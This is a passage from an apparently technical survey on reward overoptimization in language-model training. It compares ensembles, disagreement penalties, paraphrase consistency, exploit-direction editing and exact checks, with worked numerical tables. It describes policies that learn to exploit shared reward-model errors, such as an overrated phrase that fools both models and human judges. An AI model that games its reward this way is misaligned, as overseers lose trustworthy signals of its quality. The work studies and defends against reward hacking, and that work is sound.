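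Afrin and Shihab ran a small pilot that used disagreement to choose preference data for training a policy directly. The pilot had three training seeds and one outside judge, and it did not establish whether the method helps.

Adversarial training may also fix only the weaknesses that it finds. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* reports that current versions often fail to protect a model against kinds of attack not used in training. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* addresses a related problem in models that check reasoning step by step. A checker trained on a fixed list of errors often misses unfamiliar or less obvious ones, so the method trains it against an opponent that keeps the examples up to date. Something other than the checker still has to establish which steps are wrong.

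### Assumptions and evidence from outside

Answers of different true quality can receive the same scores, so detecting an error that all the ensemble's models share requires information beyond the scores. One option is to assume that certain answers deserve equal scores. *reWordBench* (2025) assumes this of paraphrases, and shows that changing a few words can reverse the preference of a leading 27-billion-parameter reward model.

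If all five members of an ensemble score an answer 2.0 and its paraphrase 0.5, they don't disagree about either. But if the two answers are equally good, at least one of the scores must be wrong by 0.75 or more. On one difficult set of questions, training a reward model to score paraphrases alike roughly halved the accuracy it lost to rewording. When used for policy training or selection, the resulting model led to better answers than a standard one in up to 59% of cases. Comparing paraphrases doesn't help with errors that remain after rewording, such as a high score for a confidently stated falsehood.

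Another source is a set of examples in which someone has marked the exploit. *HARVE* (2026) found severe failures on particular kinds of exploit in eight open reward models. It uses a small number of pairs, each with a good answer and an exploiting one, to estimate the directions in the model's features that are associated with exploits. It then removes those directions from the weights $w$ of the final layer, without retraining:

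$$w'=w-UU^\top w,$$

where the columns of $U$ are perpendicular directions of length 1. On the targeted kinds of exploit, the edited models preferred the good answer 21.1 percentage points more often than the originals, and 13.7 points more often than models fine-tuned by the stronger of the standard methods tested.

Suppose the final layer gives accuracy a weight of 1 and stylistic polish a weight of 0.5. Removing a direction that consists only of polish leaves weights of 1 and 0, as intended. If the examples mix the two, so that the estimated direction is 0.6 accuracy and 0.8 polish, the weights become 0.4 and −0.3. The edited model gives accuracy less weight and penalizes polish. But with good examples, the edit can remove an error from every member of an ensemble at once, which no disagreement penalty can do.

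The strongest outside evidence comes from an exact check, such as comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution or running tests on code. If such a check covered everything that matters, the designer could use it as the reward and would not need an ensemble. In most tasks, it covers only part of what matters. It also cannot distinguish better answers from worse ones when every answer fails, as happened in Afrin and Shihab's audit when a 1.5-billion-parameter language model failed every problem on the programming benchmark HumanEval.

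Outside checks catch more errors when designers apply them to answers that optimization has produced. Suppose again that every member overrates a phrase that appears in one ordinary answer in 10,000. A check of ten random ordinary answers would include the phrase about 0.1% of the time. If a policy has learned to use the phrase in a fifth of its answers, a check of ten of the policy's answers would include it 89% of the time. The checker still has to recognize the answer as bad, which a human judge fooled by the phrase would not do.

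### What the methods cost

The table compares the methods on computation and on both kinds of error. The last column is about an answer that all members overrate by the same amount.

| Method | Networks run per answer, for five members | Individual error | Equal overrating by all members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate reward models with a penalty | 5 | Averages and penalizes it | Misses it |
| LoRA members with a penalty | 5, with most weights in common | Averages and penalizes it | Misses it |
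| Several heads, minimum score | 1 | Reduces errors in the heads only | Misses it |
| Averaged weights | 1 | Averages it | Reduces it if the models learned it by different routes |
| Linear head with an uncertainty formula | 1 | Has no separate members | Flags it if the comparisons rarely covered such features |
| Distance from the starting policy | 1 | Has no separate members | Flags it if the features are unusual |
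| Retraining on disagreement | 1 after retraining | Corrects errors the search finds | Misses it |
| Marked examples of exploits | 1 after editing | Corrects errors like the examples | Corrects errors like the examples |

An ensemble can need more computation than its number of trainable weights suggests. LoRA members take little storage, but policy training has to run each of them on every answer to score it, which *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* calls a potentially serious bottleneck. *RewardUQ* tested LoRA ensembles and dropout only up to 4 billion parameters because of the computation they require, but tested less demanding methods up to 32 billion. The extra computation could instead go toward a larger reward model, which helped more than an ensemble in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

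The penalty can also count against good answers if they are unusual enough to make the ensemble disagree. In a summarization experiment by Zhai and colleagues, the penalty raised the gold score but lowered the score from the policy's own reward model. They suggest that the penalty kept the policy from exploring unusual answers, whether good or bad, and acknowledge that it may be too conservative about good answers close to the training data.

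An invented choice between three answers shows why a better weight may not solve this.

| Answer | True value | Mean score | Disagreement | Penalized score, weight 0.5 | Penalized score, weight 1 | Penalized score, weight 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Good but unusual | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.10 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Exploit | 0 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.55 | 1.10 | 0.65 |

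The exploit scores highest until the penalty weight exceeds about 1.43. But the good, unusual answer scores below the ordinary one once the weight exceeds about 0.83, so no weight selects the good answer. At best, a weight above about 1.43 selects the ordinary answer here instead of the worthless exploit.

Finding even that weight requires knowing that the exploit is worthless. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) addresses the same problem for a method that pools several models and needs a weight for each. The true reward can be evaluated only a limited number of times, so the method estimates its average from a small number of calibration answers and sets the weights to maximize that estimate. A designer could set a disagreement penalty the same way.

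Smaller improvements take more answers to detect. If one policy truly beats another 60% of the time, about 200 judged pairs give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the true win rate is 53%, it takes about 2,200 pairs. Comparing many weights also brings back the optimizer's curse. If ten weights are equally good and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest estimate will be too high by about 0.15 on average.

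Miao and colleagues propose measuring the share of a policy's answers that their distance test flags as outliers. A designer can use this share to choose settings or stop training early without new human judgements. But doing so relies on the assumption that unusual answers are exploits, instead of measuring the true reward. It favours a policy that stays close to its starting point, even when one that moves further away would be better.
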